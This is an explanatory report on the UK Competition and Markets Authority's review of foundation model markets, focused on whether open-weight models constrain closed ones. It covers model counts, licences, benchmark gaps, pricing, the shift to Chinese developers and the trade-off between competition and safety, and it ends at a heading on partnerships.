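# The UK Competition and Markets Authority on open models in foundation model markets

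## What the CMA reviewed and what it published

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), an independent government department not headed by a minister, is the United Kingdom's principal competition and consumer protection regulator. Between May 2023 and April 2024 it reviewed the markets for foundation models, the large AI models on which firms build products such as chatbots, writing assistants and search tools. The CMA wanted to know whether these markets would stay competitive or come to be controlled by a few large companies. It saw openly released models, which anyone can download and run, as a possible source of competitive pressure on companies that keep their models private. By the end of the review it was also worried about partnerships between model developers and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a few other firms.

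The evidence for this view is uneven. It consists of model counts, benchmark scores, economic reasoning, private testimony from firms, and a map of partnerships, a few of which the CMA later investigated. How much it can prove depends partly on what kind of review the CMA conducted.

### The CMA's powers

The review's initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), lists the legal tools the CMA could use in AI markets. The Competition Act 1998 lets it act against anti-competitive agreements and conduct, and impose heavy fines. The Enterprise Act 2002 lets it investigate a whole market and adopt remedies if competition there works badly, even if no firm has broken a rule.

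The Enterprise Act also gives the CMA its merger powers. The CMA can assess whether a deal would substantially lessen competition only if the deal qualifies as a "relevant merger situation". A deal can qualify without one firm buying another outright. It may be enough for a firm to gain "material influence" over the other's policy, the lowest degree of control that counts as a merger in UK law. This matters for AI because, as the CMA observed, firms use long-term partnerships and strategic investments as an alternative to acquisitions.

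The CMA's newest power comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which Parliament passed in May 2024, a month after the review's last paper. Under the Act, the CMA can designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. It must first establish that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a strategic position in that activity in the UK, which the CMA called a high bar. The *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (April 2024) gave computing power, mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software as examples of areas the CMA might consider, and added that the CMA had made no decision on any of them. Model development was not among the examples.

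### The review and its legal standing

The CMA launched the review on 4 May 2023, after the government asked regulators in a March white paper to work out how to support AI innovation in their own fields. The launch document, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), shares its main title with the September report. In it the CMA named three themes: competition in developing the models, their effect on competition in other markets, and consumer protection. It left out artificial general intelligence, jobs, copyright, data protection and any detailed study of the chip industry. The CMA said little about openness at this stage, using the word "open" for markets and product ecosystems but not yet for models.

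The CMA had promised a short report for early September. The report it published on 18 September 2023 ran to more than 120 pages and discussed whether open-source models would remain a key part of the market. In a second round of consultation, the CMA met over 30 stakeholders to hear their views on the initial report, held a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, and spoke to about 20 stakeholders in a final set of conversations in 2024. It then published a short update paper on 11 April 2024 and a longer one, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report*, on 16 April.

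In both April papers, the CMA set out three risks to competition, all related to the reach of the largest technology firms. On the day of the first paper, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase* that the CMA had been "curious" at the start but now had "real concerns".

The CMA used none of the enforcement powers described above for the review. For the initial report, it spoke to over 70 stakeholders, including developers, businesses that use the models, consumer and industry bodies, and academics, and it read the published research. It raised concerns but did not accuse any firm of breaking the law. It phrased most of its warnings conditionally, writing that it "would be concerned if" firms acted in certain ways.

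The CMA also did not define a market. A footnote in the initial report makes clear that it used "market" only in the ordinary sense of wherever people buy and sell a thing. In competition law, defining a market means establishing which products customers treat as substitutes for one another, and authorities normally do this before they calculate market shares or call a firm dominant. The omission is serious for open models, because a market definition exercise would test whether a free model that a business runs on its own machines is a real substitute for a paid service from OpenAI or Google. Without that test, the CMA's remarks about open models restraining closed ones are informed judgement.

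At the launch, the CMA told contributors that it did not intend to publish summaries of their evidence, although it might use the material in its report. Much of what firms said is therefore unattributed, which weakens the testimony because readers may not be able to tell whether a claim came from a developer with open models to promote or a customer with nothing to sell.

### Foundation models and the chain of supply

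A foundation model learns from vast amounts of data, and firms can then adapt it to many tasks. The initial report deals mainly with models that handle text. Training begins with software that splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then learns how likely tokens are to occur in relation to one another. It stores what it learns as numbers, which training repeatedly adjusts. The CMA separates these numbers into weights, which multiply, and biases, which add, though in common usage "weights" covers both. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model.

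Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and takes most of the computing power, often hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for days or weeks. One of the CMA's examples is the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters (weights and biases). Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia chips for 21 days. The second stage, fine-tuning, is optional and needs far less data. A developer might use a collection of legal documents to make the model better at drafting contracts, or use human ratings of its answers to discourage false and harmful ones. Fine-tuning is also cheaper than pre-training. This accounts for much of the commercial interest in open models, because a firm that can download a pre-trained model has to pay only for fine-tuning.

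These models sit in the middle of a supply chain. Chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out data centres supply the computing power. Developers use it to build models, which they release on platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock or Hugging Face. The chain ends with the applications that people use. The CMA calls model development "upstream" and the markets for applications "downstream".

The CMA calls a firm vertically integrated when it controls several stages of the supply chain, and the degree of integration varies. A cloud company may train a model in its own data centres and build it into its own products. A developer without data centres may depend on a partner for them, as OpenAI did on Microsoft. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also putting OpenAI's models into its own products. The CMA also outlined a case in which a developer trains a model on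 private infrastructure, releases it free of charge and uses it in its own services, so a firm can release an open model while keeping most of its supply chain closed.

### What "open" means

The initial report's working definition is that open-source models are "freely shared, and can be used at no cost ...", which can prohibit commercial use. A release can consist of the code, the model's architecture and the training data, so that others can repeat the training. "In some cases" it also includes the weights. A company usually develops closed-source models in private and shares them only as far as it chooses. Most outside customers reach them through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the developer's machines and receive answers, usually for a metered fee. The CMA's closed-source category also includes paid arrangements in which a customer runs the model on its own systems.

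The definition fits the best-known open models rather badly. Meta published Llama 2's weights but not its training data, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the CMA's definition. The CMA knew that its terms were loose. In one footnote it borrowed the usual meaning of open-source software, code that anyone can inspect, modify and enhance, but set aside the principles of open collaboration and unrestricted licensing that often go with it. In the next it acknowledged that people use "open" in different ways, quoted the researchers Widder, West and Whittaker, who say the word is often "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor", and mentioned that the Open Source Initiative was working on a definition for AI.

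Some of the people the CMA consulted afterwards asked for clearer terms and urged policymakers not to treat open and closed as a binary choice. The CMA therefore reproduced a scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman in its technical update report, with six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. It continued to count models as either open-source or closed.

A scale of openness describes releases more accurately, but analysing competition requires a dividing line, and the weights are the natural place to draw it. Here, an open model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, if at all. This definition of "open model" is broader than "open-source" in the software sense because it includes models with restrictive licences. It is also narrower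 than the CMA's definition in one respect. It excludes releases of code and data without weights, because a business using them would still have to pay for pre-training.

### The principles and their revision

The main output of the initial report was seven principles for the firms that develop and deploy foundation models. The CMA listed them in a press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, and confirmed a revised set of six in April 2024.

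| Principle | September 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | Kept |
| Diversity | A lasting variety of business models, both open and closed | Wider: business models and model types |
| Choice | Enough choice for businesses in how they use models | Now covers consumers too, and takes in flexibility |
| Flexibility | Freedom to switch between models or use several | Part of choice |
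| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | Kept |
| Transparency | Information about risks and limitations | Kept, with more stress on clear communication to users |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what consumers receive | Kept, with a firmer link to transparency |

The CMA merged its principles of choice and flexibility because both served the same aim. Those it consulted strongly supported using principles, though some wanted to know how the principles would work in practice and relate to the CMA's upcoming powers.

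The principles are not binding. The CMA wrote, "We urge firms to align their business practices with the principles", and attached no penalty for declining. Existing competition and consumer law still applies to these firms, and it supports some of the principles. For example, the fair dealing principle rules out tying and bundling, which can be illegal for a dominant firm. The diversity principle has much less legal support, since a developer that stops publishing its weights does not ordinarily break competition law. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) noted that the CMA planned no further regulation for the time being. Any influence the principles have is indirect, since the CMA said that they would inform its own approach, including its use of the new digital markets powers.

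Diversity is also the principle that mentions open models by name. In 2023 the CMA summarised it as "sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed". It reasoned, in a passage quoted by Clifford Chance, that open-source models can help "reduce barriers to entry and expansion". In 2024 the CMA changed the wording to diversity of "business models and model types". The revised principle still covers open and closed models, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists in brackets as part of it, but it now covers other kinds of variety too. The CMA discussed large and small models, general and specialised ones, and different ways of releasing and charging for them, and said it wanted to cover "the widest range of diversity". It added that open-source models can play a "crucial role" in supporting competition.

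The change makes openness one of several dimensions of diversity. In principle, a market could do well on some of the others, with closed models of many sizes and prices, while its open models declined. The CMA did say that a failure to sustain a range of models, including open-source ones, would concern it "if that resulted in less choice for consumers and businesses". On this reading, the CMA values open models for the choice they give customers and does not treat openness as a goal in itself.

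A year later the CMA took the same position in a joint article with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. In *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, two officials, Almond and Hayter (2025), wrote that businesses sometimes believe the regulators favour one type of release, and that this "is not the case". They wrote that the two regulators neither endorse nor oppose a firm's way of releasing a model, provided that the firm complies with the law. The article uses "open-access" in place of the earlier term "open-source", and applies it to any model with some or all of its key assets available for anyone to view, modify and use.

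## What the counts, licences and test scores showed

The CMA's numerical evidence on open models consists of a count of models, a breakdown of their licences and a comparison of test scores. It published all three in the initial report and updated the count in April 2024. The numbers are good evidence that many organisations were releasing open models, but they provide little evidence of how many customers used them.

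### How many models were open

The CMA counted models using Ecosystem Graphs, a public catalogue of foundation models that Stanford University researchers maintain. On 16 August 2023, the list in the CMA's initial report had 160 models, of which 68 (about 43%) were open, 60 were closed, 31 were limited-access and one, Suno's Bark, had no access type. A model was classed as closed only if its developer kept it entirely to itself, and as limited-access if outsiders had partial access, for example through an API. The public could not download the weights of models in either group.

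Open models made up a larger share of the models available to customers. A business choosing a model that summer had 99 available to it, more than two thirds of them open, and could not use any of the 60 internal models. The internal models still mattered to competition in applications, since a developer could use one in its own products. Bloomberg, for example, built BloombergGPT into the terminal it sells to financial firms.

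A count gives every model the same weight, so GPT-4 counts once, as does GenSLM, a model of genetic sequences from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Some entries are only parts of a system. Google's music generator MusicLM appears three times, once as a whole and twice as components, and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow appears with two of the models DeepMind used to train it. Many others were experiments or already out of date. The CMA described many existing models as a "proof of concept" and wrote that a significant proportion were earning no revenue and might never earn any. Its example was LaMDA, which Google had used to run its Bard chatbot and then replaced with PaLM 2.

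The CMA acknowledged that it had found no "systematic information, such as share of usage, number of users or revenue" to identify the market leaders. Without such data, 68 open models could make up a large part of the market or almost none of it.

### What the licences allowed

A business also needs permission to use a model commercially, so the CMA sorted the same 160 models by licence. It could not identify the licence for 84 of them, which it thought were mostly closed and limited models. Of the rest, 35 had the Apache 2.0 licence and 13 had the MIT licence, both standard permissive licences for open-source software. Three had the BSD-3-Clause licence, three had BigScience RAIL, 16 had custom or other licences, and six had no licence.

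The Apache, MIT, BSD and RAIL licences all permit commercial use, although RAIL adds conditions meant to promote responsible use. Together they cover 54 models. Even if all 54 were open, 14 of the 68 open models, or about one in five, had none of these licences. The number could be higher, because the CMA did not publish how many of the 54 were open. It warned that a business might find "limited options for the most performant models". Llama 2, the strongest open model in the CMA's test comparison, used a licence that Meta wrote itself.

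### The test scores

The comparison of test scores best indicates whether open models were good enough to compete in 2023. Its most useful column is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Developer | Weights | MMLU score | Lead over Llama 2 70B |
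|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | Open | 68.9 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 70.0 | 1.1 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 78.3 | 9.4 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Closed | 78.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 86.4 | 17.5 |

Llama 2 70B had practically caught up with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It was still 17.5 points behind GPT-4 and got more than twice as many questions wrong (31% against 14%). Among the other open models, Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2 scored 68.8, and Falcon 40B, from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, scored 55.4. The smallest Falcon scored 26.2, about as well as guessing.

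These scores are not strictly comparable, because the CMA took most of them from papers by the developers, who had tested their models in different ways. Most of the MMLU scores come from prompts with five worked examples, but Anthropic also had Claude 2 write out its reasoning before answering. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult language tasks, PaLM 2 scored 65.7 when it answered directly and 78.1 when it reasoned first. That 12.4-point difference is larger than PaLM 2's lead over Llama 2 on MMLU. GPT-4 probably does rank above Llama 2, but the exact gaps between models are unreliable.

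The CMA also warned about contamination, where test questions or their sources end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. It had heard that firms usually regarded human raters as the gold standard, but ratings are hard to compare across models because each developer sets its own tasks. The table also has gaps, for example GPT-4's missing score for BIG-Bench Hard.

### The April 2024 count

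In its technical update report, the CMA cited over 120 models released since September 2023, and over 330 in all, again from Stanford's catalogue. It classed 52 of the new models as open-source and 21 as closed or limited, which leaves at least 47 with no stated access type.

The 47 unclassified models make it impossible to tell whether openness was growing. Among the 73 classified models, 71% were open, up from 43% the previous August. But if all the unclassified models were closed, the open share of the 120 would be 43%, the same as before. The totals are also inconsistent, since 160 and 120 make 280. Perhaps Stanford's researchers had added older models, but the CMA did not explain the difference.

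In the heading above its other evidence, the CMA stated that open-source models "remain an important force for competition and innovation". It named prominent new releases, including Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, Google's Gemma and Databricks' DBRX. It also described models that other firms had built on open ones, such as Smaug-72B, which Abacus.AI made by fine-tuning a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On quality, the CMA mostly repeated what developers said about their own models, and labelled these statements as claims. Open models were improving, but so were the best closed ones. Developers of open models claimed to match or beat GPT-3.5, while Google and Anthropic claimed to beat GPT-4.

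### How far behind open models are now

Later research has supplied much of the evidence the CMA lacked. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index to compare models from different years. Llama 2 70B, an open model, scores 113 and the original GPT-4, a closed one, scores 126, so the gap in 2023 was about 13 points. Between January and May 2026, the best open model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one.

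Epoch AI also measured the gap in months. For each day in the period, it looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if an open model counts as having caught up only when its estimated score is strictly higher. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

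Epoch AI said the real gap may be wider, because closed developers do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some hosts may run the models badly.

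Amazon launched its open model Ergo on 1 December 2026. It tested Ergo and rival models on DeepSWE, a public test of coding ability, and on AI SWE, a private set of software tasks from its own businesses (Amazon, 2026). The scores are the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Developer | Weights | DeepSWE (public) | AI SWE (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
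| Ergo | Amazon, US | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo beat both closed models on the public test, but every open model trails both closed models by at least 15 points on the private test. Amazon chose the private tasks, and its own model, Ergo, scores highest among the open models on them, so Ergo's lead over Kimi is somewhat suspect. The gap between open and closed models is harder to explain by Amazon's self-interest, because Ergo trails the closed models too.

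The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a visual test using photographs of furniture assembly. The UK government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

A single measurement of the gap between open and closed models can mislead because the gap can change quickly. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), reported that the model scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That put it three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. By 4 December,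 Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same company's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap most likely widened because closed developers had released new models in between.

### Prices and actual use

The best evidence on prices and use comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The economists Nagle and Yue analysed its records in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) and found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens, at an average of six times the price of open ones. Closed models therefore earned more than 95% of the revenue. Open models were cheaper because any hosting company can download the weights and offer the same model, so hosts compete on price and speed.

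Customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. Their estimate extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market, and assumes that benchmarks measure what customers want. They suggested switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models as possible explanations, but could not separate the effects of each.

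By mid-2026 the shares on OpenRouter had reversed. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that open models generated 69.1% of the tokens for which he could compare open and closed models. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of a Mozilla report, lists open models in the top seven places by tokens.

Token shares are a poor guide to spending. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would account for about 73% of spending with 31% of tokens. Automated agents also use far more tokens than people chatting, so a few heavy users can shift the shares. OpenRouter is probably unrepresentative too, because it attracts developers who want to switch between models easily. On the other hand, its records leave out every business that runs an open model on its own machines.

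The price gap between open and closed models also varies more than it used to. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison noted that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI. Ergo costs $1 for input and $3 for output, according to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026). Open models are still often cheaper, but customers can no longer assume that the best one costs a small fraction of a closed model's price.

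### The move to Chinese developers

In the CMA's 2023 list, only seven of the 68 open models came from Chinese organisations, all of them universities or research institutes. The strongest open model in its test table was Meta's. By 2026 Chinese companies had taken the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any open model on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. According to Epoch AI, Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through an API. Muse Spark Open, a version with downloadable weights, solved 28.1% of the tasks in Amazon's private coding test, less than half of Kimi's score.

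This changes the competition the CMA described in two ways. In 2023 the main open challenger to OpenAI and Google was Meta, one of the largest American technology companies, which could stop publishing weights when its interests changed. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are outside that group, so they compete with it more independently. But a British bank or hospital may be unwilling to rely on a Chinese model however well it scores, which would leave it with fewer high-scoring open models to choose from. Ergo gives these customers another option, though its supplier is Amazon, one of the companies whose reach had worried the CMA.

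## How open models could restrain closed ones, and what could stop them

The CMA's initial report argues that an open model can act as a competitive constraint, meaning it can stop a closed developer from raising prices or lowering quality, even if the closed model is better. The CMA based this on economic reasoning and on what firms told it. In 2023 it had no usage data to show that open models were restraining closed ones.

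### The CMA's argument

Firms that build on published weights avoid the cost of pre-training. The CMA thought this could let late entrants catch up quickly and make it hard for early movers to stay ahead. But downloading a model does not give a firm the computing power or staff to train a better one, so when closed models improve, the firm has to wait for the next open release.

Fine-tuning can close part of the quality gap between open and closed models. The CMA pointed to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from Microsoft that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. For example, a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent the changes to it as the product of two smaller blocks, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Training then adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, and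 needs far fewer computing resources.

The CMA gave three examples of models that were cheap to fine-tune: Koala ($100), Vicuna ($300) and Alpaca ($600). Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's evaluation. The CMA warned that such measures are subjective and that developers tend to choose flattering ones.

A bigger problem with these examples is that all three models were built on Meta's first LLaMA, whose licence allowed only research, so businesses could not use them commercially. Vicuna was also trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and the CMA noted that OpenAI's terms may prohibit using its models to develop competing ones. A cheap imitation may perform nearly as well as a closed model, but it depends on that model, and the closed model's developer may be able to forbid the copying.

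The CMA also argued that many tasks, such as sorting customer reviews and writing product descriptions, do not need the best model. It suggested that Salesforce's specialised model, Einstein GPT, might be better at managing customer relations than a cutting-edge general model. This argument is weaker if one general model can do most tasks well without customisation, because specialised rivals will then have to come closer to the cutting edge to compete. In April 2024 the CMA still found it unclear how far businesses were using smaller or specialised models.

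### An example: sorting customer reviews

A large retailer that wants a model to sort its customer reviews by type of complaint could build a new model or fine-tune an existing one. The CMA cited March 2023 estimates by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that building a new cutting-edge model would cost $50–90 million or more, while fine-tuning an existing one on complex proprietary data would cost $1–10 million or more. A $10 million fine-tuning project would cost a fifth as much as a $50 million model.

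Few retailers would build their own model, so most would choose between fine-tuning an open model and paying for a closed one. If fine-tuning costs $1 million, BCG's lowest figure, and the retailer replaces the model after two years and pays $200,000 a year for the computing power to run it, the open model costs $700,000 a year. If a closed model would save the retailer another $100,000 a year by making fewer mistakes, its developer can charge up to $800,000 a year before the retailer has a reason to switch. This limit works even if the retailer never switches, as long as the developer believes it would switch at a higher price.

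BCG's figures are a consultancy's rough estimates and are not specific to open models. BCG also estimated that adapting an existing model to a related task costs $10,000–100,000, a range that may well apply to a job as simple as sorting reviews. The CMA's example for that range was ChatGPT, a closed product, so fine-tuning can be cheap with closed models too, and open models must offer some other advantage. Firms told the CMA that businesses may experiment with a closed model and then prefer an open one for regular use, partly to save money and partly to avoid depending on a developer that might retire the model.

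The open model also matters less if several closed developers are already competing for the retailer's business. A regulator would isolate the open model's effect by asking whether enough customers would switch to it to make a small rise in the price of closed models, usually 5–10%, unprofitable. The CMA did not try to answer this because it had not defined a market.

### Why firms give models away

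The argument depends on developers continuing to release models that cost millions to train and earn nothing directly. Some developers have non-commercial aims, but the CMA also described two commercial reasons for releasing a model. An open model can attract outside developers, whose improvements the firm can use in its own products. It can also provide a cheaper complement to what the firm sells. For example, a cloud company can sell the computing power needed to run the model, and a social network may gain when its users can produce more content at lower cost.

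These reasons are strong while a firm earns its money from something other than the model. Once it wants to sell access to the model, a free version takes away paying customers. Independent developers have no other business to pay for training. The CMA was unsure whether they could raise enough money, and suggested they might sell software that makes an open model easier to use or fine-tune.

By April 2024 some developers of open models had started to charge. The CMA reported that Mistral had released its first models openly in 2023 but put its newest ones under paid commercial licences. Stability AI had introduced a membership scheme in which commercial rights depended on the customer's tier. Microsoft, by contrast, had released its small model Phi-2 for research only at first and later under broader licences. The CMA observed that many of the most capable open models came from the best-funded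 firms. One stakeholder told it that open-source development depended on large technology companies continuing to make it available.

### What licences can take back

A developer can publish a model's weights and still restrict who uses them. Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2 but excluded firms with over 700 million monthly users, and it restricted using the model's outputs to improve other language models. The user limit affected only a handful of the largest platforms. The limit on outputs matters more for competition between developers, because training a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, is a cheap way to catch up. Under these terms, Llama 2 could help firms compete in applications but was less useful to anyone building a rival model.

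Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended distillation in August 2026, writing that it was important to protect the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Two months later Meta released Muse Spark Open under a licence whose conditions also cover the model's outputs. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that this makes it legally unclear whether firms can safely use the model to generate training data.

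The new licence also requires companies that deploy the model to get a separate agreement with Meta if they make more than $20 million a month across their whole business. This limit affects far more firms than Llama 2's limit of 700 million users. Meta permits internal use, so the retailer could probably still sort its reviews with the model. A software company of the same size that wanted to sell a review-sorting service would have to negotiate with Meta.

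Lambert says other developers of open models have also set revenue limits so that they can take a share of what hosting companies earn from their models. These fees could weaken the price competition between hosts that has kept open models cheap. But the licences may restrict firms less than their wording suggests, since Lambert expects many firms to ignore Meta's terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

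### "Open first, closed later"

A developer can also stop releasing open models once it has attracted enough users. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, warned of this tactic in June 2023, and the CMA cited the warning. A firm first uses open releases to draw in business, collect data and grow, then closes its later products to lock in customers and exclude competitors. In April 2024 the CMA repeated the concern and added that the tactic could stifle innovation by concentrating models in a few firms.

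A developer that switches to closed models cannot take back the weights people have already downloaded, so anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can keep running it. But customers don't get the weights for the next version, and an old model soon falls behind. Those who have built their software and skills around the developer's models then have a reason to pay for its closed ones. The tactic should work best when no other developer offers an open model good enough to replace the old one, so the danger depends on how many independent developers still release weights.

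### What firms told the CMA

One market participant told the CMA that some providers of open models could compete effectively with closed ones without the advantages of scale. The CMA did not name the participant, which could have been a developer of open models, but a large closed developer might say the same to show that it already faces enough competition.

The CMA also cited a leaked memo by a Google engineer, published as "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The engineer argued that open models were cheaper, easier to customise and less restricted. Competition authorities often value internal documents like this one because employees did not write them for a regulator, but the memo gives one engineer's opinion, not Google's position. Its title also overstated the threat from open models, at least for the next two years, since closed models still earned almost all the revenue on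 OpenRouter in 2025.

Another contributor, which the CMA called prominent, had released several smaller open models and told the CMA that it intended to stop developing foundation models. A statement about its own plans is better evidence than a general opinion about the market, but outsiders cannot check whether it did stop because the CMA kept it anonymous.

In the second consultation round, some stakeholders told the CMA that the variety of models was good and would probably last despite some consolidation. Others feared that disproportionate regulation would harm open models in particular. Stakeholders also said that protection against copyright claims was important when choosing a model. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had promised to cover such claims against their customers, and stakeholders doubted that every developer could afford to do the same. A business might therefore choose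 a closed model for its legal cover even if a free one were just as good.

### The Open Loop survey

*Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) provides the most detailed later evidence on what British organisations think of open models. Open Loop, a policy programme that Meta created, worked with the consultancy Accenture to run the survey, interviews and workshops it reports on, which involved 14 organisations. Participants rated open and closed models from 1 to 5.

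| Question | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Ease of development | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Diversity of models | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Security and data privacy | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Difficulty of staffing and integration (higher is harder) | 3.2 | 2.9 |

With only 14 organisations, small differences such as the one on security mean nothing. Only one organisation (7%) had experience with fully open models. The other 13 may still have used published weights, because the survey had a separate category for downloadable models, but the figure does suggest that some of the praise was for models the participants had not tried. The staffing result is more interesting because it runs against Meta's interests. Participants explained that fine-tuning an open model can take specialist skills, which public bodies struggle to afford. Switching to an open model may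 therefore cost these bodies too much for the option to put much pressure on a closed developer.

Open Loop recommended that the CMA encourage businesses to adopt open models. This recommendation goes further than the CMA's own position, which is neutral between types of release. Meta, a leading developer of open models at the time, stood to gain from the advice.

### What Meta and OpenAI did next

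The CMA noted in 2023 that OpenAI planned to release open models for commercial use "in the near future". Almost two years later, in August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Two days after that, it launched GPT-5, a more capable closed model.

Meta changed course more than once on publishing model weights. It continued to publish the weights of its Llama models after Llama 2, but kept those of Muse Spark private at its launch in April 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that can run on a personal computer. In September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it unveiled its strongest model, Muse Wonder, as a closed product, and a few days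 later released Muse Spark Open. The open model was version 1.2 (PyTorch, 2026, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*), which was older than the version Meta was already selling.

The CMA's worry about closure was therefore partly right. Meta, which developed the strongest open model in the CMA's 2023 comparison, stopped publishing its best work. But businesses still had open models to use, because Chinese developers had overtaken Meta. Lambert estimated that more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American company Reflection. Mistral, whose move to paid licences the CMA had noted, announced Mistral Large 4 in mid-October 2026 and released its weights later that month, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

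Chinese competition may also have drawn Meta back to open models. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models in America so that they could compete better with Chinese ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). Lambert finds that businesses adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta had customers to win.

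Meta and OpenAI now both give away models but keep their best ones closed. This makes commercial sense because the free model gains users without competing directly with the developer's most expensive product. Keeping the best models closed also limits how much open models can push down prices. A model like Muse Spark Open is probably good enough to sort reviews, so it can hold down the price of cheaper closed models that do similar work. But it is too far behind on difficult programming to have much effect on the price of the best models. To keep those prices down, customers depend mainly on competition between the closed developers and on the few firms that publish their strongest models.

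### Competition and safety

Having more open models may help competition but harm safety. The CMA acknowledged that criminals can get hold of open models more easily, for example to make scams more convincing, and that it is hard to maintain consistent safety measures when anyone can change the model. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, its developer can no longer withdraw the model or cut off a user, as the developer of a closed model can. This loss of control also protects customers if the developer later turns to closed models. Stakeholders told the CMA that open models can also support safety, because outsiders can examine and criticise them.

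The CMA did not try to settle this conflict. It wrote that regulation may be needed to find the right balance, and that it would keep to competition and consumer policy and leave other areas to other authorities. It asked that policies across these areas develop together. It also warned that overly burdensome rules could become a barrier to entry and concentrate the market. In 2024 it added that rules on AI should not disproportionately burden open models.

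Developers make some of these decisions themselves. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it and advised businesses to add their own safeguards. Lambert estimated that the training probably lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis's index by one point, a small loss. It is less clear how well the training remains effective after someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

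The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. The lighter rules can therefore help a small open model that sorts reviews, but not the open models most able to challenge the best closed ones.

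## What the CMA found about partnerships with the largest firms

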